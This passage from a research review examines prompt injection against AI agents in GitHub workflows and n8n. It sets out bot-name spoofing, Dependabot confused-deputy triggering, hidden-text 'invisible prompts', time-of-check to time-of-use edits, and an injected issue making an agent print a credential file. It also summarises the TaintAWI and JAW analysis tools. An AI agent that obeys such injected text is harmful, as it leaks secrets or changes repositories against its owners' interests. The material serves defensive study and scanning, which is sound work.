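| Gemini CLI Action | No | Yes | To a limited extent | Yes |
| ai-inference | No | No | No | No |

The Gemini action had the riskiest combination, because it did not check who started it and could change files and push code. The ai-inference action did not check either, but an outsider who hijacked it could do much less by default. Wiz's post is undated, but Wiz tested a Claude model from September 2025, and the defaults may have changed since.

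Wiz also showed that an agent can expose secrets other than those stored in GitHub. A workflow step that logs in to a cloud service may leave a credential file on the runner, where the agent can read it. In Wiz's test of a Gemini workflow that sorted new issues, a single issue made the agent print such a file in the run's log. Wiz reports that the default models were very cautious with secrets supplied by GitHub but did not always treat these files as sensitive.

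### Settings that admit more people

A strict default is inconvenient for an agent that has to label strangers' issues, so both OpenAI and Anthropic let owners relax it. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Security* (2025) page said that only users with write access could trigger Claude Code Action and that bots could not trigger it. A later version describes the settings allowed_bots, which admits selected bots or all of them, and allowed_non_write_users, which admits selected people without write access, or everyone.

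Anthropic labels the second setting "RISKY" and says owners should use it only for workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as one that can only edit issues. The setting works only if the workflow supplies its own GitHub token instead of using the login that the Claude GitHub app provides. Anthropic requires that app to have read and write access to a repository's files, issues and pull requests, so this condition keeps the app's broad permissions out of runs that strangers start. An owner can still supply a token with equally broad permissions.

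In February 2026, a maintainer of the action added a further safeguard, an automatic comment that asks for a security review when a pull request adds or changes this setting (OctavianGuzu, 2026, *Add non-write users check workflow*). The comment doesn't block anything. Other tools look for the same setting, including a scanner described in sisaku-security's *AI Action Unrestricted Trigger Rule*, which warns when a workflow admits everyone but accepts any list of named users.

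Some owners may have opened their agents to everyone without much thought. Tenki says that Anthropic's sample workflow for sorting issues let anyone start a run, and that other repositories copied it. Tenki sells its own AI code reviewer, so it has a commercial interest in the claim.

### Checks that trusted an account's name

Wiz found that the bot settings could let in more accounts than owners intended. Bots on GitHub often act through a GitHub App, a type of software account that anyone can create. Installing an app on a repository gives it certain permissions there, but an app the owner has never installed may still be able to open an issue on a public repository.

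If a workflow allowed all bots, Claude Code Action and Codex Action recognised a bot by its account name. Neither checked whether the owner had installed the app or given it any permissions, so a stranger's app also passed. Naming one trusted bot in Claude Code Action was safer, but if that name was unregistered, a stranger could register it and pass the check.

Wiz found another weakness in a more common arrangement, where a workflow admits Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating the outside code a project uses. An outsider could get Dependabot to act on their pull request, and GitHub would then record Dependabot as the account behind the event. The event would pass the agent's check because the name was trusted, even though the outsider had written the content and prompted the bot. Security researchers call this a confused deputy, a program with authority that is used by someone without it.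 An owner could not prevent this by choosing the name more carefully, because the event did come from Dependabot.

None of these methods worked against the default settings. Wiz did find misconfigured workflows in use, in repositories with more than 200,000 stars combined. Users star projects to bookmark them, so this total shows that some of the projects were popular but not how many were vulnerable.

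According to Wiz, OpenAI responded by adding a more precise setting for admitting individual bots and by no longer treating Dependabot as trusted. Anthropic instead revised its documentation to make clear that the bots an owner admits don't need write access. Unlike OpenAI's changes, this revision protects only owners who read the documentation.

### Checks that workflow authors can add

For actions without a check, Wiz recommends adding a condition to the workflow file so that the job starts only if the commenter's author association is on a list. Author association is a label GitHub attaches to a comment to show the author's relationship to the repository, such as owner, organisation member or collaborator.

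OpenWrt, which develops an operating system for routers, uses this approach even though its agent is based on Claude Code Action. The job in its *Claude Code Review* workflow runs only if an owner, member or collaborator comments on a pull request and includes a particular phrase. A note in the file describes these people as users with write access, which is only roughly true because an organisation may have members who can't write to a particular repository. By default, Claude Code Action checks the person's actual permission, which is more exact.

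A condition on the job also takes effect earlier than a check inside the action. If the condition fails, none of the job's steps run. By the time a check inside the action fails, earlier steps may already have fetched code or logged in to a cloud service.

Another option is to start the agent only when a maintainer applies a label. sisaku-security recommends this, using labels that only people with write access can apply. It suits projects that receive many issues from strangers, since a maintainer can glance at each one and choose which to send to the agent. However, this takes some of the maintainer's time, and it doesn't work for an agent whose job is to apply the first label.

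Both methods turn direct triggering into indirect triggering, since a stranger may still have written the code that OpenWrt's agent reviews.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows checks who starts the agent and limits what the agent can do afterwards. GitHub made the product generally available on its Free, Team and Enterprise plans on 28 October 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*).

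GitHub's presentation of the product shows a workflow divided into four jobs:

1. An activation job checks authorisation and cleans the input.
2. The agent runs in an isolated container with read-only access.
3. A detection job, which has no permissions, looks for malicious output.
4. A separate job makes the change, with only the permission it needs, such as permission to comment on issues.

The later jobs guard against anything harmful that the first one lets through. In GitHub's *Under the hood*, the designers assume that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it is allowed to use. They therefore keep secrets out of its container, including the model key, which stays in a separate program that forwards the agent's requests to the model provider. A firewall limits which internet addresses the agent can reach, and the system logs its network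 traffic, model requests and tool use so that owners can investigate afterwards.

The agent can't change the repository directly. It proposes changes, which wait until it has finished. Software then discards types of change the author hasn't allowed, limits the number of changes, such as to three pull requests per run, and removes secrets and unwanted content such as web links. Like the cap on model use, this limit applies to each run and doesn't restrict the number of runs.

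Rojas notes that authors can also require a person to review the proposed changes before any job that writes to the repository can start. Unlike someone approving a first-time contributor's pull request, this reviewer sees what the agent proposes to do, but only after the agent has run and the owner has paid for it.

GitHub has also worked on controlling what the agent reads. *Under the hood* promised controls based on the role of whoever wrote the content. By the public preview in June 2026, GitHub said that agents read content subject to "integrity filter rules", which appear to be those controls. Such a filter could help with GitHub's sample agent that writes a daily status report.

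Owners can still bypass many of these protections through configuration. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that the protections don't cover write permissions a workflow's author grants directly or custom jobs the author adds. Two agents built with the same product may therefore have very different safeguards.

### How many workflows use these agents

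Wiz's study reports that over 12,000 public workflows used Claude Code Action and over 1,000 used Gemini CLI Action, but it doesn't explain how Wiz counted them. Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub's code in September 2026 and found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Claude Code Action, 2,200 that refer to Codex Action and 1,600 that refer to Gemini CLI Action.

Use of Claude Code Action probably grew between the two counts, but the counts may not measure the same thing, so their ratio is not a reliable growth rate. One repository can contain several workflow files, and a file may refer to an action without running it. According to Rojas, GitHub had not disclosed adoption numbers for Agentic Workflows by mid-November.

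Claude Code Action leads these counts, which is mildly reassuring because outsiders can't start it by default. But a search for the action's name also finds workflows whose owners have opened it to everyone. Researchers have to check the events, conditions and settings in each workflow file to learn how many agents a stranger can start.

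## Tracing outsiders' text to an agent by static analysis

Wang and colleagues built TaintAWI, a tool that uses static analysis to examine workflow files automatically, without running them. In May 2026, they described what it found in 13,392 workflows.

### Two patterns of agentic workflow injection

Agentic workflow injection (AWI) is a flaw in which text that an outsider controls enters an agent's prompt, or something else the agent reads, and influences what the agent or the rest of the workflow does with the workflow's authority. In an older flaw, script injection, a workflow pastes an outsider's text into a script and the runner executes part of it as code. Unlike script injection, which requires valid code, AWI can work with ordinary sentences because it depends on how the model interprets them.

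Wang and colleagues distinguish two patterns. In Prompt-to-Agent injection, the outsider's text reaches the prompt of an agent that has tools, and the agent may misuse them. In Prompt-to-Script injection, the text influences the model's answer, and a later script in the workflow uses that answer to change something. The second pattern doesn't require an agent, since the model only has to return text.

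The attacker in their threat model is an external user or a contributor with few privileges. This attacker can open issues, submit pull requests and post comments, but can't change workflow files, repository settings, protected branches or secrets. The researchers exclude attacks that break into the runner, escape a sandbox or exploit a bug in an action's own code.

### Sources, sinks and sanitizers

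Taint analysis marks untrusted data as tainted where it enters a program and follows it to places where it could do harm. The analyst has to define both ends, along with whatever makes a path safe. The paper writes these definitions as a triple:

T = ⟨Src, Snk, San⟩

Src is the set of sources, the values that an outsider can write. They include comments, reviews, discussions, branch names, commit messages, and the titles and bodies of issues and pull requests. A workflow can also pass on the whole record of an event, which TaintAWI treats as a source because it contains several of these fields.

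Snk is the set of sinks, the points where an outsider's influence can take effect. For Prompt-to-Agent injection, the sink is the prompt of an action that runs an agent. For Prompt-to-Script injection, it is a later operation that changes something, such as editing an issue or pushing code.

San is the set of sanitizers. In most taint analysis, a sanitizer cleans the data, for example by removing dangerous characters. Nothing comparable exists for plain language, so the sanitizers here are guards that keep outsiders away from the agent. Action-level guards are settings of the action that runs the model, such as a list of permitted users. Workflow-level guards are conditions that the workflow's author adds, such as a check on the commenter's relationship to the repository or a label that only maintainers can apply. TaintAWI does not count a prompt telling the model to ignore injected instructions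 as a sanitizer, because the model reads that prompt together with the hostile text.

To apply these definitions, the researchers needed to know which inputs of each action become prompts, which outputs contain text generated by the model, and whether the action can check who is calling it. They collected 1,035 actions, mostly from the AI category of GitHub's marketplace, of which 1,033 had a metadata file they could analyse. A language model read each action's metadata, documentation and source code and filled in a record with a fixed format. Two researchers then checked 100 random records by hand and agreed with 95.9% of the entries. They also reviewed the most widely used actions in full.

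Of the 1,033 actions, 160 run an agent, 572 call a language model without giving it tools, and 301 turned out not to use a language model. The workflow can supply a prompt to 453 of the actions, and 371 pass the model's output to later steps. Only 21 can check the caller's identity.

That last figure understates how common the checks are in practice, because an action with five users counts the same as one with 5,000. The 21 include Claude Code Action and Codex Action, which appear in 5,212 and 492 of the workflows and together account for about 43% of the sample.

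### Building the graph and following the text

TaintAWI first converts each workflow file into a structured record with three levels: the workflow, its jobs, and the steps in each job. From this it builds a dependency graph:

G = (V, E_cf, E_df, α)

V is a set of nodes, each representing a value or a place where something runs. E_cf contains the control-flow edges, which show what can run after what, and E_df contains the data-flow edges, which show where a value can go. α holds details about each node, such as the job it belongs to.

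Some data-flow edges lie within a single step, as when a workflow inserts an issue's title into a prompt. Others connect steps, jobs or separate workflow files, because a workflow can save a result under one name and read it elsewhere under another. TaintAWI also analyzes short scripts to detect, for example, whether they copy a value into a new variable or write it to a file. Finally, it uses the records of the actions to mark which nodes are prompts, model outputs or guards.

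It then applies five rules. In the table, τ(u) = ⊤ means that node u is tainted, u ⇝ v means that data can flow from u to v, and A is one use of an AI action.

| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | u ∈ Src → τ(u) = ⊤ | Text that an outsider can write is tainted. |
| 2 | τ(u) = ⊤, u ⇝ v → τ(v) = ⊤ | Anything that receives tainted data becomes tainted. |
| 3 | τ(u) = ⊤, u ∈ Prompt(A), A ∈ Agentic → P2A | Tainted data in an agent's prompt is a Prompt-to-Agent path. |
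| 4 | τ(u) = ⊤, u ∈ Prompt(A), v ∈ Output(A) → τ(v) = ⊤ | If a model's prompt is tainted, so is its output. |
| 5 | τ(v) = ⊤, v ∈ Output(A), v ⇝ w, w ∈ Snk_P2S → P2S | Tainted output that reaches a sensitive operation is a Prompt-to-Script path. |

Rule 4 is the main departure from ordinary taint analysis, which follows data as a program copies or transforms it. A model's answer might contain none of the outsider's words and still depend on them, so TaintAWI assumes that any outside text in a prompt can influence everything the model returns. The analysis doesn't account for the model's resistance to injection, so the tool would produce the same report for a model that follows every injected instruction as for one that almost never does.

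The last step is reachability analysis, which discards paths that outsiders can't use. TaintAWI checks the trigger, the conditions on each job and step, the permissions, and the action's own settings. It treats a workflow that starts on issues, issue comments or public pull requests as open to outsiders unless it finds an effective guard. A guard set to admit everyone does not count. TaintAWI reports a vulnerability only if an outsider can reach a tainted path after all the guards apply.

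### The issue labeller, step by step

The labeller from openai/codex, the paper's main example, contains both patterns. Opening an issue starts the labeller, so the issue's title and body are tainted under Rule 1. The first job inserts the outsider's text directly into the prompt of Codex Action, so the prompt is tainted under Rule 2. Codex Action runs an agent, so under Rule 3 this is a Prompt-to-Agent path.

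Rule 4 then taints the agent's final message, which should be a list of labels. The first job publishes this message as its output. The second job reads that output into a variable, and its script extracts the labels and runs a command that adds each one to the issue. That command changes the repository, so the flow counts as a Prompt-to-Script path under Rule 5.

TaintAWI then looks for guards. The workflow sets Codex Action's list of permitted users to a wildcard, which admits everyone. The second job has a condition, but it checks only that the first job wasn't skipped, not who opened the issue. TaintAWI therefore keeps both paths in its report. If the maintainers had left Codex Action on its default setting, which requires write access, the graph would have contained the same two paths, but TaintAWI would have discarded them.

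The paper counts this workflow as one vulnerability, even though the agent path may allow more harm than the script path. Its total of confirmed cases doesn't show how severe each one is.

### From 13,392 workflows to 496 cases

Wang and colleagues searched non-forked GitHub repositories for workflow files that use any of the collected actions. The table gives the main counts in order.

| Stage | Count |
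|---|---|
| Actions analysed | 1,033 |
| Actions that can check the caller's identity | 21 |
| Workflows that use at least one collected action | 13,392 |
| Workflows with a tainted path | 881 |
| Tainted workflows with an effective guard | 362 |
| Workflows reported as vulnerable | 519 |
| Reports confirmed as exploitable under the threat model | 496 |

About 6.6% of the workflows had a tainted path, and 3.7% were confirmed cases. Agents in the other workflows may still read outsiders' text, because TaintAWI mostly finds text that the workflow itself places in a prompt. An agent can also start with only an issue's number and fetch the text with one of its tools. The researchers recommend this design, with restricted fetching commands, as safer than mixing an issue's text into the maintainers' instructions. It may well be safer, but the model still reads the outsider's text. Since an issue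 number isn't a source, TaintAWI would probably find no tainted path in such a workflow.

The researchers reviewed all 519 reports by hand and rejected 23 as false alarms, which gives a precision of 95.6%. Calling a workflow "exploitable" is a judgement about how it is set up and doesn't mean that anyone has successfully attacked it. The researchers acknowledge that a static analyser can report paths that are hard to exploit in practice, for example because a secret is missing or the workflow fails when it runs. The model might also refuse.

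Issue titles and bodies were a source in 429 of the 496 cases (86.5%). Pull request titles and bodies were a source in 50, comments and reviews in 24, and branch or commit details in 18. Some workflows are counted in more than one category. GitHub's restrictions on pull_request_target therefore do not affect most of these cases.

The Prompt-to-Script pattern appeared in 419 cases and the Prompt-to-Agent pattern in 103, with 26 workflows showing both. The breakdown by action shows that the model had tools in exactly those 103 cases. The other 393 all use GitHub's ai-inference, an action that sends a prompt to a model and returns the model's text. So only about a fifth of the confirmed cases involve an agent in the usual sense of a model that can take actions.

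A model without tools can still contribute to serious harm, as one of GitHub's own templates showed. The template, summary.yml, used ai-inference to summarise each new issue and then posted the summary as a comment. It inserted the model's answer into a shell command before the shell read that command, so the shell could run part of the answer as code. The runner held a token that could write to issues. GitHub fixed the template in late February 2026, but the fix didn't reach projects that had already copied the file. The older version accounts for 93 of TaintAWI's 519 reports.

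Of the confirmed cases, 391 could lead to a change on GitHub, such as a new label, a comment or an edit. Shell commands or tools could be reached in 307 cases, and files in 81. Only 4 involved sending data over the network. These categories overlap, and the first includes trivial changes as well as damaging ones.

TaintAWI's counts also don't separate direct from indirect triggering. One case is gemini-scheduled-triage, an example workflow that Google published for its Gemini action. Judging by its name, the workflow apparently runs on a schedule. It gathers issues, asks Gemini which labels they need, and passes the answer to a script. The script checked that the labels were valid but not that the issue numbers belonged to the issues Gemini had received. Text in one issue could therefore change the labels on a different issue or pull request.

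### What the guards contributed

When the researchers switched off the guard analysis, TaintAWI reported 881 workflows instead of 519. The guard analysis therefore removed 362 reports without losing any of the 496 confirmed cases, and it cut the share of false alarms from about 44% to 4.4%. A scanner that only checks whether outside text reaches a prompt would therefore have warned maintainers about many agents that strangers can't start.

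However, the manual review covered only what TaintAWI reported, so it couldn't reveal a guard that the tool had wrongly accepted. Such mistakes are plausible because a check can look effective in a workflow file and still let a stranger through. Wiz's finding about Dependabot showed this for a check that named one trusted bot.

Of the 881 workflows, 306 had only an action-level guard, 27 had only a workflow-level guard, and 29 had both. In total, 335 (38.0%) had a check in the action, and only 56 (6.4%) had one added by the workflow's author. Wang and colleagues conclude that relying on workflow authors is fragile and that action developers should build in access control by default.

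The difference supports that recommendation, although the two figures don't cleanly compare how careful owners were. Claude Code Action has a built-in guard, so the 335 include many people who may never have considered whether they needed one. Some workflow authors who added no condition of their own may also have known that the action already had one. The figures are more worrying for actions without a built-in check, where a workflow-level guard is the only kind available.

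### Gated and ungated actions compared

The two most widely used actions in the sample have very different rates of confirmed cases. Claude Code Action, which by default admits only people with write access, appears in 5,212 workflows and 13 confirmed cases. GitHub's ai-inference, which has no such check, appears in 795 workflows and 393 confirmed cases. Dividing cases by workflows gives about 0.2% for Claude Code Action and 49% for ai-inference.

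We would expect this if default checks prevented exposure, but the actions also have different uses. Claude Code Action runs an agent that can edit code, which owners may want to reserve for their own team. People often use ai-inference for small public tasks meant to respond to strangers, such as summarising or moderating new issues. A project might choose ai-inference because it wants outsiders to start the workflow, and in that case the missing check did not cause the exposure.

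Copying also inflates the count for ai-inference. If all 93 copies of the old summary.yml are among the confirmed cases, removing them leaves 300 cases in 702 workflows, or 43%. That rate is still very high, but other workflows may be near-copies that the researchers didn't count as copies.

Comparing only actions that run agents removes part of the difficulty. The table calculates the rates from the paper's counts.

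| Action | What it runs | Built-in caller check | Workflows | Confirmed cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | Agent | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| Codex Action | Agent | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| claude-code-base-action | Agent | No | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
| Gemini CLI Action | Agent | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| ai-inference | Model without tools | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

Both agents with a check have lower rates than both agents without one. The most useful comparison is probably between Claude Code Action and claude-code-base-action, since both come from Anthropic and the one without a check has a rate about 35 times higher. But owners chose which action to use, and those who wanted to serve strangers had a reason to pick the one without a check. The numbers of cases are also small. A default check probably reduces exposure, but these comparisons don't show by how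 much.

### Other scanners, and what TaintAWI misses

The researchers ran four other tools on the same workflows. Prompt Injection Scanner looks for steps with AI-related keywords and checks whether outside text enters them. The security company Aikido's rules for OpenGrep, a pattern-matching tool, mainly flag outside text placed directly in a prompt. Argus is an academic taint analyser for GitHub workflows, and CodeQL is the analysis engine behind GitHub's code scanning. Argus and CodeQL had no built-in support for AI actions, so the researchers gave them TaintAWI's list of agent prompts to use as sinks.

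| Tool | Alerts | Prompt-to-Agent cases found (of 103) | Prompt-to-Script cases found (of 419) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection Scanner | 2,079 | 78 | 0 |
| Aikido's OpenGrep rules | 1,658 | 73 | 0 |
| Argus | 831 | 66 | 0 |
| CodeQL | 1,486 | 76 | 0 |
| TaintAWI | 519 | 103 | 419 |

TaintAWI has a perfect coverage score because the researchers measured coverage against the 496 cases they had confirmed from TaintAWI's own reports. They used these cases because no one has a complete list of vulnerable workflows. A real vulnerability that only CodeQL found would not improve CodeQL's result in this table.

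Most of the gap also comes from TaintAWI being the only one of the tools that follows influence through a model into its output. The researchers chose not to add this feature to Argus or CodeQL because that would have meant rebuilding the central part of TaintAWI. On Prompt-to-Agent cases alone, the other tools found 64% to 76% of what TaintAWI found. Without Rule 4, TaintAWI found only the 103 Prompt-to-Agent cases. Removing the links between steps, jobs and workflows reduced this further to 89, while removing the analysis of scripts left 442.

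The other tools raised far more alerts per confirmed case. Prompt Injection Scanner raised about 27, and Argus raised about 13, the lowest of the four. A maintainer with one repository might tolerate that, but it would be a heavy burden for someone responsible for hundreds.

To estimate how many vulnerabilities TaintAWI had missed, the researchers reviewed by hand 400 alerts that it had not reported, 100 from each of the four other tools. They found 13 real vulnerabilities (3.25%). If the same share held for all such alerts, TaintAWI would have missed between 65 and 190 cases, depending on how far the four tools' alerts overlap. This estimate is rough because it excludes vulnerabilities that every tool missed, and the review was less likely to find Prompt-to-Script cases, which the other tools don't look for.

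The 13 misses came mainly from gaps in TaintAWI's definitions and in its handling of scripts. The tool depends on its records of the actions, which go out of date as developers release new ones or change old ones. It analyses simple shell scripts and inline JavaScript, but it can fail to trace data through complicated scripts, scripts stored in separate files, or commands that a script assembles while running. The sample is also incomplete because it includes only workflows that use one of the collected actions, which leaves out those that start an agent directly from the command line.

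This kind of analysis is fast enough for GitHub or a large organisation to run every time someone changes a workflow file. TaintAWI analysed all 13,392 workflows in a little over 12 minutes on one large server, and half of them took less than a hundredth of a second each.

GitHub has since extended its own scanning to prompt injection. Its July 2026 changelog entry for CodeQL 2.26.0 announced a check of JavaScript and TypeScript code for injection into a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests* also mentions AI applications scanning, which detects risks such as indirect prompt injection in AI applications and agents. Owners have to switch it on separately from GitHub's other AI-based scanning. GitHub's descriptions of the two additions cover flaws in an application's code but don't mention working out who can start a workflow,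 the step that removed 362 of TaintAWI's 881 reports.

### How maintainers responded

The 496 confirmed cases were in 440 repositories. Other people had already reported 153 of the cases, but the maintainers had not fixed them by the time of the study. The remaining 343 were new.

Wang and colleagues prioritized the 187 new cases in repositories with at least one star or one successful workflow run. The other 156 were in repositories with neither, so nearly half of the new vulnerabilities may be in projects that hardly anyone uses or in workflows that have never worked. The count of 496 is therefore a better measure of how often people write unsafe workflows than of how many active projects an attacker could harm.

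The repositories for 102 of the 187 cases offered no private way to report a vulnerability, so the researchers asked the maintainers to set one up and withheld the technical details. The researchers formally reported the other 85 cases and received 26 responses. By the time the paper appeared, maintainers had fixed 21 cases and accepted 3 more, and two of the fixed cases had entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

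The responses covered 23 repositories with more than 130,000 stars in total, but openai/codex had over 75,000 of these, and 14 had fewer than 400 each. Google acknowledged the problem in its example workflow, corrected the file and revised its security guidance. By then, more than 100 other workflows had adopted the example or something close to it. OpenAI acknowledged the report about its issue labeller, but the paper does not list the labeller as fixed.

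## Working out which events can start an agent, directly or through an insider

TaintAWI follows an outsider's text to a model and then discards the paths that a guard blocks. JAW, a tool that Fendley and colleagues presented in May 2026, instead starts by determining whether someone without privileges can cause an event that makes a workflow reach its agent. It then runs the workflow to see what the agent reads and whether outside text can hijack it. Their paper, *Comment and Control*, shares its name with an attack that co-author Aonan Guan disclosed in April and that SecurityWeek described in *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

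JAW covers GitHub Actions and n8n. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes n8n as an open-source platform where people build workflows by connecting nodes in a visual editor. A trigger node starts the workflow when, for example, a form or chat message arrives, and supplies the workflow's first data. Later nodes might call a model, query a database or send a reply.

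### A graph with conditions on its edges

The conditions that decide whether an event reaches an agent can be spread over several files and programming languages. One of the paper's cases is a vulnerability involving Google's official action for running its Gemini agent. A workflow reads a comment, checks that it begins with a set prefix, and passes the text to a second workflow. That workflow calls the action, whose code is in another repository, and the action starts an agent whose code is in a third. The conditions are split among workflow files, JavaScript and shell scripts. Google has since fixed the vulnerability.

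JAW translates all of this into one structure, the guarded workflow graph:

G = (V, E, v₀, V_A, λ, ι)

V is the set of vertices, which include triggers, tasks such as jobs, pieces of code, and points where the workflow branches or rejoins. Some vertices are "summaries", which stand for code that JAW can't analyse. E is the set of edges, which show what can run next. v₀ is an artificial starting point connected to every trigger, and V_A contains the vertices that may call an agent.

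The label λ gives each edge a guard and a transfer. The guard is the condition that must hold for the run to take that edge, and the transfer records how taking the edge changes the workflow's data. Finally, ι lists the values that each piece of code reads and writes.

To find the agents, JAW looks for n8n's built-in agent nodes, for actions on a prepared list, and for code that starts an agent from the command line or calls a model with tools. TaintAWI's sample leaves out the command-line cases, which make up a growing share of newly detected agentic workflows. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) traced the history of agentic workflows in about 6,300 GitHub repositories and found that command-line calls accounted for 7.3% of newly detected workflows in the second quarter of 2025 and 27.6% in the third quarter of 2026.

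### How conditions add up along a path

JAW lists the paths that lead from an event that outsiders can trigger to an agent, ignoring the guards at first. It then works through each path using symbols in place of real values. A field that an outsider can write, such as a comment's text, becomes a symbol that can take any value, while facts that the platform fixes become constants. JAW doesn't treat secrets, repository settings or approvals by privileged people as free symbols, because the outsider can't choose them.

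At each edge, JAW adds the guard to the conditions it has already collected, then updates the data:

Φ₀ = true

Φᵢ = Φᵢ₋₁ ∧ γᵢ, with γᵢ evaluated using Σᵢ₋₁

Σᵢ = δᵢ(Σᵢ₋₁)

Here γᵢ and δᵢ are the guard and transfer on edge i, and Σ is the current state of the workflow's data. Φ is the path condition, which joins all the guards so far with "and" (∧).

When the path reaches an agent, JAW passes the final condition to Z3, a constraint solver from Microsoft Research. Z3 determines whether any values for the symbols would make the whole condition true. JAW can express guards that test, for example, whether two values are equal, whether a value is on a list, or whether a text begins with, contains or matches something.

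The result is one of three verdicts:

- **Feasible:** an outsider could supply values that satisfy every guard, and JAW could interpret every guard that matters for reaching the agent.
- **Infeasible:** no values that an outsider could supply satisfy all the guards.
- **Unknown:** the answer depends on something JAW can't analyse, such as a script that the workflow downloads while running, or a loop that is too complicated.

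If a path is feasible, the solver also returns values that satisfy its conditions. JAW uses them to build a test event, adding any earlier steps that the event needs, such as opening an issue before commenting on it.

JAW doesn't pass agents on "unknown" paths to its later stages, so it may miss some that outsiders can start. Fendley and colleagues don't report how many paths received each verdict.

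### A worked example

Suppose a workflow starts whenever someone comments on an issue. It saves the comment's text in a variable called "request", then runs an agent only if the text begins with "/label" and the commenter is a member of the organisation. Let b be the comment's text and a the author association GitHub reports for the commenter.

| Step | Guard | Change to the data | Path condition so far |
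|---|---|---|---|
| Someone comments | None | None | true |
| Save the comment | None | request = b | true |
| Check the word | request begins with "/label" | None | b begins with "/label" |
| Check the author | a = MEMBER | None | b begins with "/label" ∧ a = MEMBER |

The guard on the word refers to "request", which the earlier transfer shows is the comment's text. An outsider writes that text and can easily satisfy this condition. The other condition requires a to be MEMBER, but GitHub sets that value and an outsider can't change it. An outsider's comment can't meet both conditions, so the path is infeasible.

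If the owner removes the author check, the path becomes feasible and the solver might return "/label" as a comment that works. If the owner instead moves the check into a script that the workflow downloads each time it runs, the verdict is unknown.

An author check can also reject insiders. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, point out that GitHub reports members with private membership as contributors, so the workflow above would turn them away. Admitting all contributors would solve this, but it would also admit outsiders who have had a pull request merged.

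The set word stops the agent from running on every comment but gives little protection, since anyone can read the workflow file in a public repository. An attacker still has to include it, because text that doesn't satisfy the condition for starting the agent never reaches the model. Fendley and colleagues tested this on nine combinations of three workflows and several models. With full information, JAW hijacked the agent in all nine. A variant that received a sample event but not the condition failed in eight. With the condition but no information about how the workflow builds its prompt, JAW failed in only one.

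### When an insider starts the run

The verdict of "infeasible" means only that an outsider can't start the agent alone. Suppose an outsider opens an issue and a member comments "/label" below it. The comment begins with the right word and its author is a member, so the agent runs and reads the outsider's issue. The author check worked correctly, but it examined only the person who wrote the comment.

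This is indirect triggering. The member may have reviewed the issue first, but Fendley and colleagues describe two ways hostile content could get past that review.

GitHub builds the page people see from raw text, and some kinds of raw text don't appear on the page. An agent usually receives all of the raw text, so the member and the agent read different versions of the same issue. The paper calls the text the member doesn't see an "invisible prompt", and it includes text in collapsed sections, which the member could open but may not.

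Nakibly and Babo searched for hidden text in 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments posted between August 2025 and September 2026. About 4.9 million (3.4%) contained some, after the researchers filtered out routine bot markers. Most of it was unrelated to AI, such as notes to people filling in a template. In 2,281 items, the hidden text was directed at AI, and two thirds of these came from projects coordinating their own agents. Only 43 were attacks, which the researchers define as attempts to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests. A maintainer who treated all hidden text as hostile would raise many false alarms.

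The count of 43 attacks is a lower bound because it excludes attacks in visible text and covers only a partial sample of comments. It also doesn't separate direct from indirect triggering. Twenty-four attacks addressed a particular agent that the project ran, usually one that sorts issues and may start as soon as someone opens an issue. The other 19 addressed any agent that read the item, which could include one that an insider started later. Nine attacks named the target agent's own tools or output fields, so those attackers had apparently read the workflow file.

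Hidden text can also stay online for a long time before an insider starts an agent that reads it. When Nakibly and Babo checked again on 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and unchanged. Some were in issues that maintainers had closed, which doesn't remove the text.

Removing hidden text before the agent reads it helps with this problem. The researchers replayed the 43 attacks against five models with simulated tools. The smallest model at least partly followed 8 of them, and the other four followed none. With the hidden comments removed, no model followed any. However, removing all hidden text also removes the hidden instructions that projects write for their own agents, so Nakibly and Babo recommend removing only the hidden text that outsiders wrote.

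An outsider can also change content after an insider has checked it, which security researchers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The outsider posts something harmless, such as a comment, the code behind a pull request, or a file that an issue refers to. An insider or an automated check accepts it, and the outsider changes it before the agent fetches it.

How a workflow passes content to its agent affects this risk. If the workflow copies an issue's text from the record of the event, the agent gets the text as it was when the insider acted. If the workflow passes only the issue's number, the agent reads the text as it is when it opens the issue. Wang and colleagues advise passing only the number. That may suit an agent that starts on every new issue, but when an insider has to approve the issue first, it gives an outsider more time to change the text.

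Checking the caller's identity isn't enough in either case, because the caller is authorised. The workflow would also need to check who wrote the content and whether it has changed since the insider saw it. GitHub's integrity filter for Agentic Workflows appears to address authorship. Fendley and colleagues recommend restricting who can start an agent, giving it fewer credentials and tools, and limiting where it can send data. The last two measures still help if an insider overlooks something.

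Ogenrwot and colleagues found identity checks restricting who can start the agent in 85% of agentic workflows triggered by issues or comments, and in 55% of the 327 that use pull_request_target. The researchers detected these checks automatically and warn that their results are not a definitive security assessment. But if most of the checks work, indirect triggering is probably the main way for an outsider to reach those agents.

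### Events in the study's list

An appendix to *Comment and Control* lists the events that JAW treats as open to outsiders, along with the content an outsider controls in each.

| Platform | Event | Content an outsider controls |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Issue opened, labelled or edited | Title and body |
| GitHub | Pull request | Title, description, branch name, commit messages and changed files |
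| GitHub | Comment, review or discussion | The text, and a discussion's title |
| GitHub | Push via a fork | Commit message, author's name and email address |
| GitHub | Wiki edit | Page name, summary and content |
| GitHub | Fork | The fork's name and description |
| n8n | Webhook (a request sent to a web address) | The contents of the request, including files |
| n8n | Chat or Telegram message | The text and attached files |
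| n8n | Form | Field values and uploaded files |
| n8n | Email | Sender, subject, body and attachments |

The list is longer than Wiz's list of untrusted events, partly because it includes some events for which an outsider may supply only the content. For example, an outsider normally can't label an issue but can write the issue that an insider labels. An outsider also can't push to the main repository, so "push via a fork" probably refers to commit details that arrive when a maintainer merges the outsider's work.

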